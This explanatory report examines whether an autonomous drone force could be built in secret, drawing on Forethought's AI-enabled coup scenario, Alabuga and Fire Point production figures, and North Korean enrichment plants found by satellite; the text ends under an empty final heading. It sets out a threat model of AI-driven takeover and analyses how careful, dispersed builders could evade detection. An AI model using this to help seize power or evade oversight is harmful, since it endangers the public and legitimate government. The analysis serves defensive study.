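# Could an Army Be Built in Secret? How States and Open-Source Investigators Detect Covert Military Production

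## What a covert buildup is and who looks for one

A covert buildup is the production or assembly of a military force that its makers try to hide or disguise. Governments have done this to get around treaties and embargoes, as have armed groups trying to stay out of governments' reach. Much of what outsiders know about detecting covert buildups comes from arms control, where inspectors and intelligence analysts have spent decades looking for missiles, enrichment plants and chemical weapons that countries had promised not to make.

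People who study the risks of advanced AI are now interested in covert buildups too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is a report from Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. It says that building a significant force today is "inherently slow and visible" because it takes many people a long time. They expect that somebody would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge a national one. But they argue that AI could change this by speeding up weapons design and replacing human workers in factories.

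### The build-out scenario

Forethought thinks military AI could serve a coup through a "rapid, secret build-out", in which the plotters make their own autonomous force of armed drones or robots that can carry out missions with few or no human operators. A head of state or a senior officer might abuse procurement procedures to raise a personal guard. An executive at a company with a near monopoly on the best AI might build up so much industry that the company could switch to making weapons when challenged. Most of the other routes Forethought describes depend on the state's own forces having already fielded military AI, which someone then commands, hacks, or has programmed with a hidden loyalty.

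The report illustrates the corporate version with a short story. A company automates its own AI research, then replaces its employees. It invents years' worth of technology in months, takes in trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. Very little is secret up to this point. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital.

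Davidson drew the distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on risks from AI. In one version, a few factories that supposedly make industrial robots actually make small military drones, with no workers on the floor to notice. In the other, the company expands openly and with public approval, then switches to arms within a few months. Satellite analysts looking for hidden sites might find the secret factories, but they would find nothing suspicious at the open ones, where only the intention to make arms is hidden.

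Davidson's guess, given to 80,000 Hours, was that a coup would take "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones", since it has only to seize symbolic targets and intimidate the right people. Forethought points to coups that succeeded with only 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. These cases only partly support the argument, because the soldiers belonged to an army whose other units stood aside, and it is far from obvious that officers would stand aside for a company's drones.

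Davidson is also unsure that this route would work. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he called it "basically unclear" whether a head of state could seize power with only exclusive access to powerful AI, without first getting loyal systems into the official military. He said a group of automated factories, perhaps inside a military research project, could be enough if one accepts the "more sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligent AI.

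### Site, purpose and owner

Builders can hide where the work happens, what it is for, and who the customer is. A tunnel hides the site, a sign reading "agricultural drones" hides the purpose, and a front company hides the customer by buying or shipping goods on its behalf. Few builders need to hide all three, and outsiders can know a good deal about one while knowing almost nothing about another.

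AI chips give a rough idea of how much harder it can be to locate equipment than to identify its owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. The gap somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, but the owners of most of these chips were not trying to hide them.

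Purpose is probably the easiest of the three to disguise, because so much of what goes into a drone is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Finding electric motors, batteries and cameras doesn't by itself show that someone is building weapons. Davidson expects the builders to exploit this. He told 80,000 Hours that they could say they were just making general-purpose robots, and people could argue for a long time about how easily anyone could arm them. He also imagines a network of subsidiaries whose common owner is not apparent, which would hide the owner as well as the purpose. Forethought proposes that oversight should depend on what machinery could produce, whatever its owner intends. This rule would make a cover story much less useful, but it would also bring a good part of the ordinary robotics industry under supervision, which is a serious drawback if the number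 of plotters is close to zero.

### Search and monitoring

Hidden work produces signatures, which are observable signs such as buildings, heat, power use, shipments or talk. A signature's value depends a great deal on whether the watcher already has a suspect. *Search* means finding an unknown site, and *monitoring* means watching a site already under suspicion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same distinction for secret AI projects. Agencies can spy on organisations they already consider high-risk, or they can try to work out who else might be likely to start one, using the kinds of human and signals intelligence once used against covert weapons programmes.

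Search is much harder because false alarms can far outnumber real finds. Suppose an image test correctly flags 90 per cent of drone plants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other factories. If analysts run it over 10,000 factories, one of which is a drone plant, they will get about 100 false alarms and probably one correct flag, so any given flag has less than a 1 per cent chance of being right. But if an informant's tip has already made it even odds that a particular building is the plant, a flag from the same test on that building is about 99 per cent likely to be right.

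Real searches face the same problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes surveying power grids for secret data centres, but notes that roughly 500 data centres worldwide already draw more than 10 megawatts. A large load is therefore a reason to look closer, but weak evidence of a secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise expects satellite images and public reports to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

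### From an anomaly to a response

Stopping a covert buildup takes five steps. Someone notices an anomaly, such as a warehouse that takes in far more explosive than a quarry would need. Someone correctly identifies it as weapons production. Investigators then attribute it, meaning they establish who is behind it. A government or another body with power decides what to do, and someone carries out the decision. The order can vary, since investigators sometimes know the owner before they know the product, and the work can stall at any step.

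The *detection lag* is the time from the start of the buildup to its correct identification. The *response lag* is the time from that identification to effective action against the buildup. Arms controllers have long treated these as separate problems. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of German, Russian and American specialists, begins its account of verification by asking whether illegal activity can be detected, who decides that it is illegal, and what happens next.

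A case from the end of the Cold War shows both lags. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles and prohibited their possession after 1988. The United States learned that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany also had SS-23s only in 1990, at least a year after the ban took effect, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Identifying these missiles did not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, because none of the three countries was a party to it.

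An early warning may also fail to count as identification because nobody believes it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the EA Forum, considers a company that secretly lets AI accelerate its own research. The essay lists what might give the company away, including leaks, energy use, fundraising and foreign spies, and asks what an employee could say publicly that people would not dismiss as hype. If the episode lasts only a few months, society may not adjust in time. A reader added that a company could stage false leaks in advance, so that the real one would sound like another false one. Documents or logs would help a whistleblower more than a bare statement.

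All this gives a simple test. Secrecy matters only if the force is ready before the detection lag and the response lag have both run out:

time to build < detection lag + response lag

Suppose a plant needs 18 months to produce a usable force. If outsiders identify the plant after 14 months and take another 6 to stop it, the force will be ready two months before they succeed. If they take only 3 months to respond, they will stop the plant one month before the force is ready. But if AI cut the building time to 9 months and outsiders still needed 14 to identify the plant, the force would be ready before they had identified it.

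"Ready" needs a careful definition. According to the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 study of verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, total certainty is unobtainable, so the question is what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. Likewise, watchers can tolerate missing a workshop with fifty drones in it, but not a stockpile large enough for a small group to take a capital. Estimates of how many drones that would require vary enormously.

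The response lag may be harder to shorten. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could speed up technology far more than it speeds up people or institutions. They imagine the last century's events running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of institutional delay is perhaps more telling. The US medicines regulator had to give 15 days' public notice of a meeting on a Covid vaccine, and held it almost a month after the trial results came out. A government that believed drones were about to surround its parliament would presumably not wait for a notice period, but a company with good lawyers and a plausible product could keep it from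 reaching that conclusion for some time.

### How weak channels add up

No single channel of evidence has to be good. Let each channel have some chance of missing the buildup in a given year, and call these chances m₁, m₂ and so on. If the channels are independent, the chance that all of them miss is the product, and the yearly chance of detection is what remains:

P(detection) = 1 − (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

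If five weak channels, such as satellite images, power records, customs data, informants and leaked files, each have only a 20 per cent chance of catching the buildup in a year, the probability that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance of detection is therefore 67 per cent in one year and 89 per cent over two. This is the best argument for thinking that large secrets fail. By the same formula, a faster buildup is less likely to be detected. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of detection is 43 per cent for a buildup that takes six months and 24 per cent for one that takes three.

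The weak point is the assumption that the channels are independent, because they often fail together from a shared cause. The most obvious is size. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile, which leaves fewer traces for informants and in public records. Small buildings are also harder to tell apart from the air. Skill is another shared cause, since builders careful enough to put a plant underground are likely to be careful about invoices and telephones too.

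Suppose the average risk of detection stays at 20 per cent per channel, but half the builders are careless and run a 38 per cent risk in each channel, while the other half are careful and run 2 per cent. The chance that the five channels together catch a builder in the first year is then 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when every builder runs the same risk. Over two years it is 59 per cent instead of 89, because most of the builders still uncaught after the first year are careful ones. A careful builder faces only about a 10 per cent chance of detection a year. These numbers are invented, but in general a long list of channels gives more reassurance about careless builders than about careful ones, who need more watching.

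Dependence between sources can also help detect a buildup. Satellite analysts can use an informant's tip to decide where to point the camera, and customs officers can use a photograph to work out which importer to look up. They may then confirm within days a site they would never have found in a search.

### Who is looking

Intelligence services have the widest reach, with informants, intercepted communications and their own satellites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests adding financial intelligence and even sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project. Customs officers see what crosses a border but rely heavily on the paperwork to identify it. Regulators have records of building permits, grid connections and explosives licences, though hardly any regulators would be looking for signs of a military buildup.

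Inspectors can enter a site where a treaty or law allows it. Those from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear plants against the designs their owners have declared, a process called design information verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar check on data centres to rule out hidden rooms. Open-source investigators are researchers and journalists who work from public, commercial or leaked material without access to a state's secret sources, and some specialise in commercial satellite images. These investigators cannot compel anyone to answer, but they can publish their findings and do not need government permission to start.

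The number of these watchers a builder must evade depends on who the builder is. A domestic company faces all of them. A head of state gives orders to several, and a faction, meaning a group inside a state that pursues its own ends, may control the agency responsible for noticing a buildup. For builders like these, several terms in the formula go to 1 at once, and detection may depend on foreign services, journalists and insiders willing to talk.

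## How large a plant an autonomous force would need

The main reason to expect that somebody would notice a secret army is that its weapons have to come out of factories, and factories are large. How large depends on how many machines the builders want and how long they can wait:

floor area = floor area per monthly drone × (drones wanted ÷ months available)

"Floor area per monthly drone" means the space a plant needs to make one drone a month. The only good source for this figure is a real plant, and the best documented one is in the Alabuga special economic zone, an industrial park near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,100 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border. Russia makes the Shahed-136 there, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that carries a warhead and explodes when it hits its target. It flies a route programmed before launch, so it is autonomous only in a modest sense. A drone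 that chose its own targets would probably need better chips and software, but not a much bigger factory.

### Alabuga's floor area and output

*A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026), a satellite-image study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, measures four main assembly halls. Two cover about 38,000 square metres each and the others 22,300 and 19,300, or about 117,600 in total. The factory reportedly makes more than 5,500 drones a month, so it has about 21 square metres of assembly hall for each drone it makes per month.

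The halls are a small part of the site, which has up to 116 buildings on 2.82 square kilometres and finished housing for about 20,000 people. Dividing the site's whole area by the same output gives 513 square metres for each drone made per month, but much of that area is open ground and car parks. A fairer figure counts only the halls and the four working support facilities whose floor area Bermudez and colleagues give. Those facilities probably make components or store goods. Together with the halls, they have 252,100 square metres of floor space, or 46 for each drone made per month.

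The output figure is less certain than the areas. Bermudez and colleagues acknowledge that images can't confirm a production rate, and *Russia built a massive drone factory to pump out Iranian-designed drones*, by Cotovio, Vandoorne and colleagues, attributes the 5,500 to Ukrainian military intelligence. That figure probably includes decoys. A Ukrainian intelligence spokesman quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia can produce up to 2,700 Shahed-type drones per month, intelligence says* put output in September 2025 at 2,700 attack drones a month, plus decoys. Counting only attack drones, the halls need about 44 square metres for each drone produced per month.

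The ratio has also changed over time. In *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*, Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024) used the Ukrainian air force's counts of drones in the sky to estimate that the plant made 256 a month from April to December 2023 and 444 a month in the first eight months of 2024. Alabuga had only its two original halls in both periods, so it used about 297 square metres for each drone it made per month in 2023 and 171 in 2024. If the later figures are right, each square metre now yields about 14 times as many drones as in 2023, or seven times as many if decoys don't count. An analyst who measured the roof in 2023 and assumed a constant ratio would have badly underestimated production in 2025.

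Both numbers have changed again since the study. Zoria's *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (2026) reports that Russia had added five more production halls by September 2026. The same month, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* reported an expansion of over 1,000 hectares and said Russia planned to make up to 11,000 attack drones in August.

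### A stock of 10,000 drones

Ukrainian hackers obtained a plan for one of the original halls, and the investigative group InformNapalm published it. According to Censor.NET's *Plan is to produce up to 10 thousand kamikaze drones a year*, the plan allotted 40,000 square metres to "composite, assembly and testing production" and set a target of 10,000 drones a year. That is 833 a month, or 48 square metres for each drone produced per month, close to the 44 calculated from the halls' later output of attack drones. The two figures match partly by luck, because Alabuga needed years and several more buildings to reach that rate.

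Ten thousand is also Tom Davidson's guess at how many drones a coup might take. The table scales each ratio to a one-time stock of that size.

| Basis | m² per monthly drone | 10,000 in 6 months | 10,000 in 12 months | 10,000 in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four halls, all 5,500 units | 21 | 36,000 m² | 18,000 m² | 9,000 m² |
| Four halls, 2,700 attack drones | 44 | 73,000 m² | 36,000 m² | 18,000 m² |
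| Leaked plan for one hall | 48 | 80,000 m² | 40,000 m² | 20,000 m² |
| Two halls at 2023 output | 297 | 495,000 m² | 247,000 m² | 124,000 m² |
| Whole complex, including open ground | 513 | 855,000 m² | 427,000 m² | 214,000 m² |

An experienced producer would need between 18,000 and 40,000 square metres of production floor, or one large hall, to build 10,000 drones in a year. Satellites would easily spot the hall, but it would look ordinary. The zone's brochure, SEZ Alabuga (2024), offers civilian tenants standard halls of up to 38,000 square metres, and lists a mineral-wool plant of 88,710 square metres and a glassworks of 104,920. The first two drone halls began as a routine building project in 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine, and an analyst could not have told from their size what they were for.

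A new producer would do worse than the figures in the first three rows. Trucks were delivering equipment to Alabuga's halls in August 2022, but Bermudez and colleagues date regular production to about September 2023. By Albright and colleagues' figures, Alabuga made roughly 5,850 drones in the 17 months from April 2023 to August 2024. It fell short of 10,000 even with two big halls, Iranian instructors and the full support of the Russian state. A secret builder would need a much shorter start-up period, which AI might make possible.

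### Workers, power and materials

Alabuga planned to employ 810 people on each of three daily shifts, according to documents obtained by The Washington Post. Faragasso and Albright (2024), in *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone*, found over 1,100 people per day shift in another leaked plan, including designers and support staff. 112.ua's *Russia increases production of 'Shaheds' under international sanctions*, which repeats Associated Press figures, gives a planned staff of 2,600 for 6,000 drones a year. At that rate, making 10,000 drones a year would take about 4,300 people. The estimate falls to about 3,000 if we assume instead that the 20,000 people the complex can house make 5,500 drones a month. This second estimate is very rough, because some residents do other work and some workers live elsewhere.

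Finding these people was much harder than finding a building. Faragasso and Albright cite a leaked letter showing that Alabuga's drone projects had filled only 16 of 479 posts in December 2022. The management then very publicly recruited teenagers and foreign women, many under false pretences. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) cites a count of 745 paid placements and reviews for Alabuga's technical college on 550 Russian YouTube channels, and says the zone added 25,000 jobs in 2025. A secret builder could hardly advertise like that, but one with capable robots would not have to, and would not need the dormitories, car parks and covered walkways that make Alabuga look so large from above.

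The power figure is the weakest part of the estimate. The brochure lists a supply of 350 megawatts for the zone, and nobody outside knows how much of it the drone halls use. If they and their support buildings used 15 per cent, roughly their share of the zone's facilities, that would be about 52 megawatts. A plant making 10,000 drones a year would then need about 8 megawatts. The true figure is probably lower, because other plants in the zone make glass and mineral wool and run furnaces.

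The materials are easier to estimate. Defense One's *Russia may be trying to build 10,000 attack drones a year* (2024) gives the weight of a Shahed-136 as 200 kilograms, so 10,000 would weigh 2,000 tonnes. That is less than six tonnes a day over a year, which is modest traffic for a factory, though drones and their parts are bulky. Estimates of the warhead's weight range from 40 to 90 kilograms, so the warheads would total 400 to 900 tonnes. The builders would also need 10,000 engines and at least 1.3 million electronic components, based on the 130 per drone in the Alabuga inventory. Some of this cargo might attract attention, although a lorry or two a day would not.

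### What the assembly halls leave out

A hall's floor area reflects only the work done inside it. Alabuga began by reassembling Iranian drones, then made airframes and fitted them with Iranian engines and electronics. Its engineers considered the engine their most complex task, but by mid-2025 the plant was making engines from aluminium bars. Analysts and intelligence officials told Cotovio and colleagues that 90 per cent of production stages by then took place in Russia. Electronics remained a weakness. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded that Russia could not keep up its pace without Chinese components, according to Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*. Anyone who buys these parts can use a smaller plant but must deal with more suppliers, any of whom may keep records or ask questions.

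Explosives take up little room but are hard to pass off as civilian. Albright and colleagues say other Russian firms probably supply Alabuga's warheads, so the floor area of its halls doesn't include that work. In 2025 workers built a concrete structure of 36 by 23 metres beside the halls and covered it with earth. Bermudez and colleagues think it may store warheads. It adds less than 1 per cent to the area of the halls, but a maker of civilian robots would probably find it harder to justify than any other building on the site.

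Storage could matter more than production. Alabuga sends its drones to the army as it makes them, while plotters would have to store theirs until they acted. If each crated drone takes up nine square metres and the crates are stacked three high, 10,000 drones would need 30,000 square metres of warehouse, about as much as the plant itself. The plant and warehouse together would cover perhaps 50,000 to 70,000 square metres, still less than the glassworks.

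The space needed for testing is harder to estimate. Developers have to fly a new design outdoors, and the Shahed's engine is so loud that Ukrainians call the drone a flying moped. Russia can also learn from its nightly attacks on Ukraine and correct faults in the next batch. Plotters would have no such practice, and their drones would have to work the first time. The Washington Post reported that about a quarter of the drones Iran shipped to Alabuga arrived damaged, so plotters with a stock of 10,000 might be able to launch considerably fewer.

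### Many small sites instead of one large one

The floor space can be spread across many sites. Fire Point, a Ukrainian company, makes about 200 long-range strike drones a day at more than 50 sites across the country, its co-founder Denys Shtilerman said in an interview reported in ArmyInform's *200 Drones per Day* (2026). One of its models carries a 105-kilogram warhead 1,000 kilometres. Odessa Journal's *Fire Point*, reporting the same interview, gives a total floor area of about 200,000 square metres but puts the number of sites at more than 500.

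At 6,000 drones a month, this is about 33 square metres for each drone made per month, well within the range from Alabuga. Dispersal therefore seems to require little extra floor space. The average site would be about 4,000 square metres if there were 50 sites, the size of a mid-sized warehouse, or 400 if there were 500, the size of a large garage. Building a stock of 10,000 drones in a year would take about 28,000 square metres, or seven of the larger sites or 70 of the smaller ones.

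The company also seems to need far fewer people. It employs roughly 3,700, according to DroneXL (2026). That is about 500 person-years per 10,000 drones, compared with 3,000 or more at Alabuga. Some of the difference may come from bought-in parts, and the output figure is the company's own claim. However, its floor area and staff also cover missile work, so only part of each goes to drones.

Fire Point is the best evidence that a large force can be built without a conspicuous factory. Russia has satellites and agents, and a strong motive to find the company's production sites, yet Fire Point was still making "hundreds" of drones a day in July 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Fire Point makes 'hundreds' of drones daily, company says*. The company rejected underground plants, partly because building them would be easy to detect.

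But Fire Point hides from a foreign enemy with its own government's help. Its suppliers, landlords and employees have little reason to report it, and Ukrainian officials have simplified the paperwork. If a private plotter ran 70 workshops, the neighbours of any one of them could call the police. A head of state who controlled the police would be in a position much closer to Fire Point's.

Smaller drones make the problem worse. Just Security reports that Ukrainian firms were producing up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day by early 2026. At that rate, they could together make 10,000 in ten days. An interceptor is a poor substitute for a Shahed, but a force meant to operate inside one city doesn't need drones with a range of 1,000 kilometres.

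### How the aim changes the answer

Killing a few leaders might take a hundred drones. Making that many in a year at Alabuga's ratios would require between 180 and 400 square metres, the size of a small workshop. Agents have already smuggled drone forces of roughly this size into enemy territory. The footprint argument, which holds that a force must come from a plant too big to miss, does not apply to a force this small.

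A coup that would once have needed a few battalions is an intermediate case. If Davidson's figure of 10,000 is about right, the plotters would need one large hall or several dozen workshops, and the argument only partly applies to them. Outsiders could see the hall, but they would need purchase records, signs of explosives or a leak from an employee to tell it from any other factory.

The number is very uncertain, and the Shaheds that Alabuga makes may be the wrong machine. Russia had launched about 7,550 Shaheds at Ukraine by the end of August 2024, and has since launched many more, without bringing down the government. Ukraine shot down about 86 per cent of those launched in the 17 months to that August. A larger share would get through if plotters attacked a capital that wasn't expecting it, but a drone that blows itself up can't guard a parliament or arrest a minister. For that, the plotters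 would need machines that can patrol, or people willing to follow the drones in. Small patrol drones might take less factory floor space to build than Shaheds, and ground robots might take more, but how much less or more can't be worked out from Alabuga's figures.

Military planners often use a rule of thumb that occupying a country takes about 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, or a million for a country of 50 million. If one machine no harder to build than a Shahed could replace each soldier, making a million in a year would take 1.8 to 4 million square metres of production floor, or 15 to 34 times the floor area of Alabuga's four halls. At 5,500 a month, Alabuga would need 15 years. The footprint argument is strong at this scale, because nobody could hide that much industry.

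However, it works only against builders who need to hide the industry, and the company in Forethought's corporate scenario doesn't need to hide it. Floor area would show roughly how large a force that company could make, but not how quickly it could switch its production lines to weapons.

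## What satellite images have caught and missed: North Korea's enrichment plants

One large hall could produce 10,000 drones in a year. Satellites would photograph it many times, but analysts might not recognise it. North Korea's uranium enrichment plants provide a long public record of how well analysts identify such sites. The plants are smaller than Alabuga's halls. The main building at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang, covers less than 6,000 square metres, and about 17 years passed before anyone publicly identified it.

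An enrichment plant is a building where uranium gas passes through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, linked in groups called cascades, to concentrate the isotope that bombs and most reactors need. 38 North, a website that analyzes North Korea, often using satellite images, explained in *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* that plutonium reactors are easy to find and watch from above, but centrifuge halls have few outward signs.

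### What an image analyst works with

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The sharpest commercial satellites have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to show cars, windows and rooftop cooling units, but each covers only a narrow strip at a time, so somebody has to decide where to point it. Planet Labs uses a large fleet of small satellites to photograph nearly all the world's land about once a day, at roughly 3 metres. In those images, a building of 120 by 47 metres is a block of about 40 by 16 pixels. An analyst can tell that the building is new and roughly how big it is, but not whether it has cooling units on its roof.

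The revisit rate, or how often a satellite photographs the same place, matters because the most informative views of a factory are available only during construction. Foundations and columns show the floor plan until the roof covers them, and after that analysts see only a rectangular roof. They can search archives for images of the earlier stages, but those images may not exist. For Kangson, Google Earth had an image of farmland from 2001 and no other until 2009, when the plant was virtually complete, according to The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs.

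Analysts then compare the site with known enrichment plants, looking at the length and width of the hall, cooling units, power lines, walls and fences, and staff housing. None of these features is unique to enrichment, so analysts need a good example to compare against and some reason to suspect the site.

Monitoring a known site is much easier than searching for an unknown one. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, and the walled compound of its newest enrichment plant covers 0.02. To monitor that compound, an analyst needs only one small image and last month's to compare it with. Without knowing where to look, the analyst would have to examine about six million patches of that size. Software can do this, but it produces many false alarms.

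### The hall inside an old building at Yongbyon

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) kept a continuous presence at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, from July 2007 until the government expelled them in April 2009. Engineers there later said that work on a centrifuge hall began that same month, inside a building previously used to make fuel rods. Hecker, a former director of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had walked through the building in February 2008. When his hosts took him back on 12 November 2010, he thought at first that it was new. He had expected a few small cascades of centrifuges, but from an observation deck he saw more than a thousand machines, and the chief process engineer told him there were 2,000.

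Satellite images from 2009 and 2010 do show renovation and then a new blue roof, 120 metres long, on part of the old building. But a new roof on an old factory could have many explanations, and much of the work took place under existing roofs, which hid the layout. North Korea had told the UN Security Council in September 2009 that its enrichment experiments were nearly complete, so outsiders knew about the work but not its location.

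On the same visit, Hecker saw a small reactor under construction, which his hosts said they had started only that July. Analysts had already spotted it in satellite images because it was a pit 7 metres deep in open ground. The enrichment hall was further along, but nobody had recognised it in the 19 months since work on it began. North Korea had probably been running a second enrichment plant elsewhere for years, and Hecker concluded that such a plant would be difficult to detect.

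### Kangson and a leaked name

Builders broke ground at Kangson in 2001 and had finished the outside of the main building by January 2003. A US intelligence source told The Diplomat that the United States noticed the construction in 2007 but didn't suspect a nuclear role until 2010. The public learned of the site through a leak in 2018. Press reports that May and June described a secret enrichment plant, calling it first "Kangsong" and then "Kangson", the name US intelligence used.

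Kangson was the colonial-era name of Chollima, a steel town near the capital. Jeffrey Lewis, who leads a team of open-source investigators at the Middlebury Institute in California, knew that American agencies often name sites after nearby towns, so he searched only the area around Chollima. He ruled out one large facility after another until he had a candidate.

The Diplomat published the find and the evidence for it in July 2018. A kilometre-long wall enclosed the site. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, the main roof was bare while snow lay on the buildings around it, which suggested heat inside. A mural and a probable obelisk suggested that the leader had visited, but state media had never shown a visit there, though they had covered visits to every other large plant nearby. Apartment blocks inside the wall could have housed scientists. A US government source also confirmed the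 location. The article called the site an enrichment plant without qualification, but Lewis told the magazine that his team couldn't say whether it was one, only that the building was suitable and nothing obvious counted against it.

In December 2020, 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* reviewed this evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Obelisks and murals stand at many kinds of North Korean workplaces. The windows suggested an upper floor, and centrifuges sit on concrete pads that 38 North thought too heavy to go upstairs. 38 North also saw no sign of air conditioning, which centrifuges need, or of workshops to maintain them. A plant at full capacity should have needed 40 to 60 uranium cylinder transfers a year, but governments watching the site had reported none. 38 North thought Kangson was more likely a machine shop making centrifuge parts,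 and that only an inspection could settle the matter.

No inspection followed. In August 2024 the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* still noted only that Kangson shared infrastructure characteristics with the Yongbyon plant. Less than three weeks later, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a centrifuge hall at an unnamed site. That November the agency's head, Grossi, reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the photographs were consistent with Kangson's main building and a new annex, and he called Kangson an undeclared enrichment facility. Its identification as an enrichment plant is still an inference, but hardly anyone now disputes it.

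The 2020 rebuttal was careful but almost certainly wrong, because it relied on how an enrichment plant ought to look, and North Korea's engineers had built theirs differently. The missing cylinders proved little. In 2021, 38 North calculated that the Yongbyon plant should have made 300 to 400 cylinder transfers since 2012 if it had run at full capacity, and it found none of those in the images either. Photographs from 2026 show centrifuges on both floors of a newer plant. The IAEA has described that plant's cooling capacity as similar to Kangson's, so Kangson presumably has cooling that the analysts couldn't see.

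### The building that analysts recognised

On 9 December 2024 a commercial satellite photographed a grid of freshly dug holes in a support compound at Yongbyon. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* reports that columns and roof trusses were up by 30 March 2025, a roof covered the central hall by 10 April, and the outside was complete by 26 May. On 9 June the IAEA told its board that it was monitoring a new building at Yongbyon with dimensions and features similar to Kangson's.

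Lewis and Lair (2025), who had been watching the same site, measured a central hall about 95 metres long and 24 wide, with offices around it. They compared it with a 2002 image of Kangson under construction and with Kahuta, the Pakistani plant whose director, A.Q. Khan, had supplied North Korea with centrifuges. The original halls at Kahuta and the first two at Yongbyon are 93 metres long.

Beyond Parallel, the North Korea project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was more guarded. In June 2025 it thought it needed more information to confirm the building's use. The following April, its *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) listed cooling units, a probable standby generator and a power line, but still advised caution. It cited Kumchang-ni, a suspected nuclear site where American inspectors found only empty tunnels in 1999. It also noted that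 the new compound had no monuments, whereas monuments had been one of the clues that pointed to Kangson.

North Korea again provided the confirmation. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) describes photographs that state media published on 3 June 2026 without giving a location. They show Kim between rows of centrifuges at a newly commissioned plant. Within days, the IAEA matched the interior to the new building. After comparing the photographs with satellite images taken during construction, the agency identified the building in its August report as Yongbyon's second enrichment facility, according to *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (The Korea Times, 2026).

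| Plant | Work began | First correct identification | Detection lag | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Yongbyon hall | April 2009 | November 2010 | 19 months | North Korea showed it to Hecker |
| Kangson (US intelligence) | 2001 | 2010, as a suspicion | about 9 years | not public |
| Kangson (public) | 2001 | July 2018 | about 17 years | leaked name, then an image search |
| New Yongbyon building | December 2024 | June 2025, as a suspicion | 6 months | likeness to Kangson |

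If only confirmed identifications count, the lag was 18 months for the new building and 23 years for Kangson. But a well-founded suspicion is often all a government has. In this case, it came a year before the plant opened, and nobody stopped the work.

### Better satellites or prior knowledge

Satellites improved between the construction of Kangson and that of the new building at Yongbyon. The new building's floor plan was visible from above for about four months, and analysts had a series of sharp images from that period. If those images had had a gap like the one in Google Earth's early coverage of Kangson, analysts would have seen only a finished rectangular building with a blue roof.

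Still, prior knowledge probably mattered more. The United States had far better satellites than the public did, yet by its own source's account it took three years after noticing Kangson to suspect it. Commercial satellites had photographed the renovation at Yongbyon a year before Hecker's visit, and the new hall two months before it. In both cases analysts had the images but didn't know what they showed. By 2025 they could compare the new building with Kangson, and the IAEA based its statement on that comparison. According to 38 North, the new building doesn't look like the older plant at Yongbyon, so an analyst who knew only the older plant might well have overlooked the new one.

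The location helped too, because analysts expect nuclear construction at Yongbyon. Satellite images have been much less useful for finding plants elsewhere than for following construction there. If North Korea had put the same building in an industrial town, analysts would have had to distinguish it from ordinary machine shops. In 2020, 38 North thought Kangson looked more like the military factories in nearby towns than like an enrichment plant. A US source told The Diplomat in 2018 about a third secret enrichment site. Press reports now name Kusong as the third location, but 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) says there may be other plants that nobody has publicly identified.

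Monitoring has become very fast. Builders began extending the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September 2026, and Zwirko (2026) reported the work from Planet Labs images about two weeks later, on 29 September, in *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*. The IAEA publicly described the extension on 18 November, some weeks after the exterior was complete, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

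A covert drone factory would get none of this attention unless someone already suspected it. Analysts also have no case comparable to Kangson that involves an autonomous force. The closest is the drone plant at Alabuga, whose halls look ordinary.

### What stays hidden under the roof

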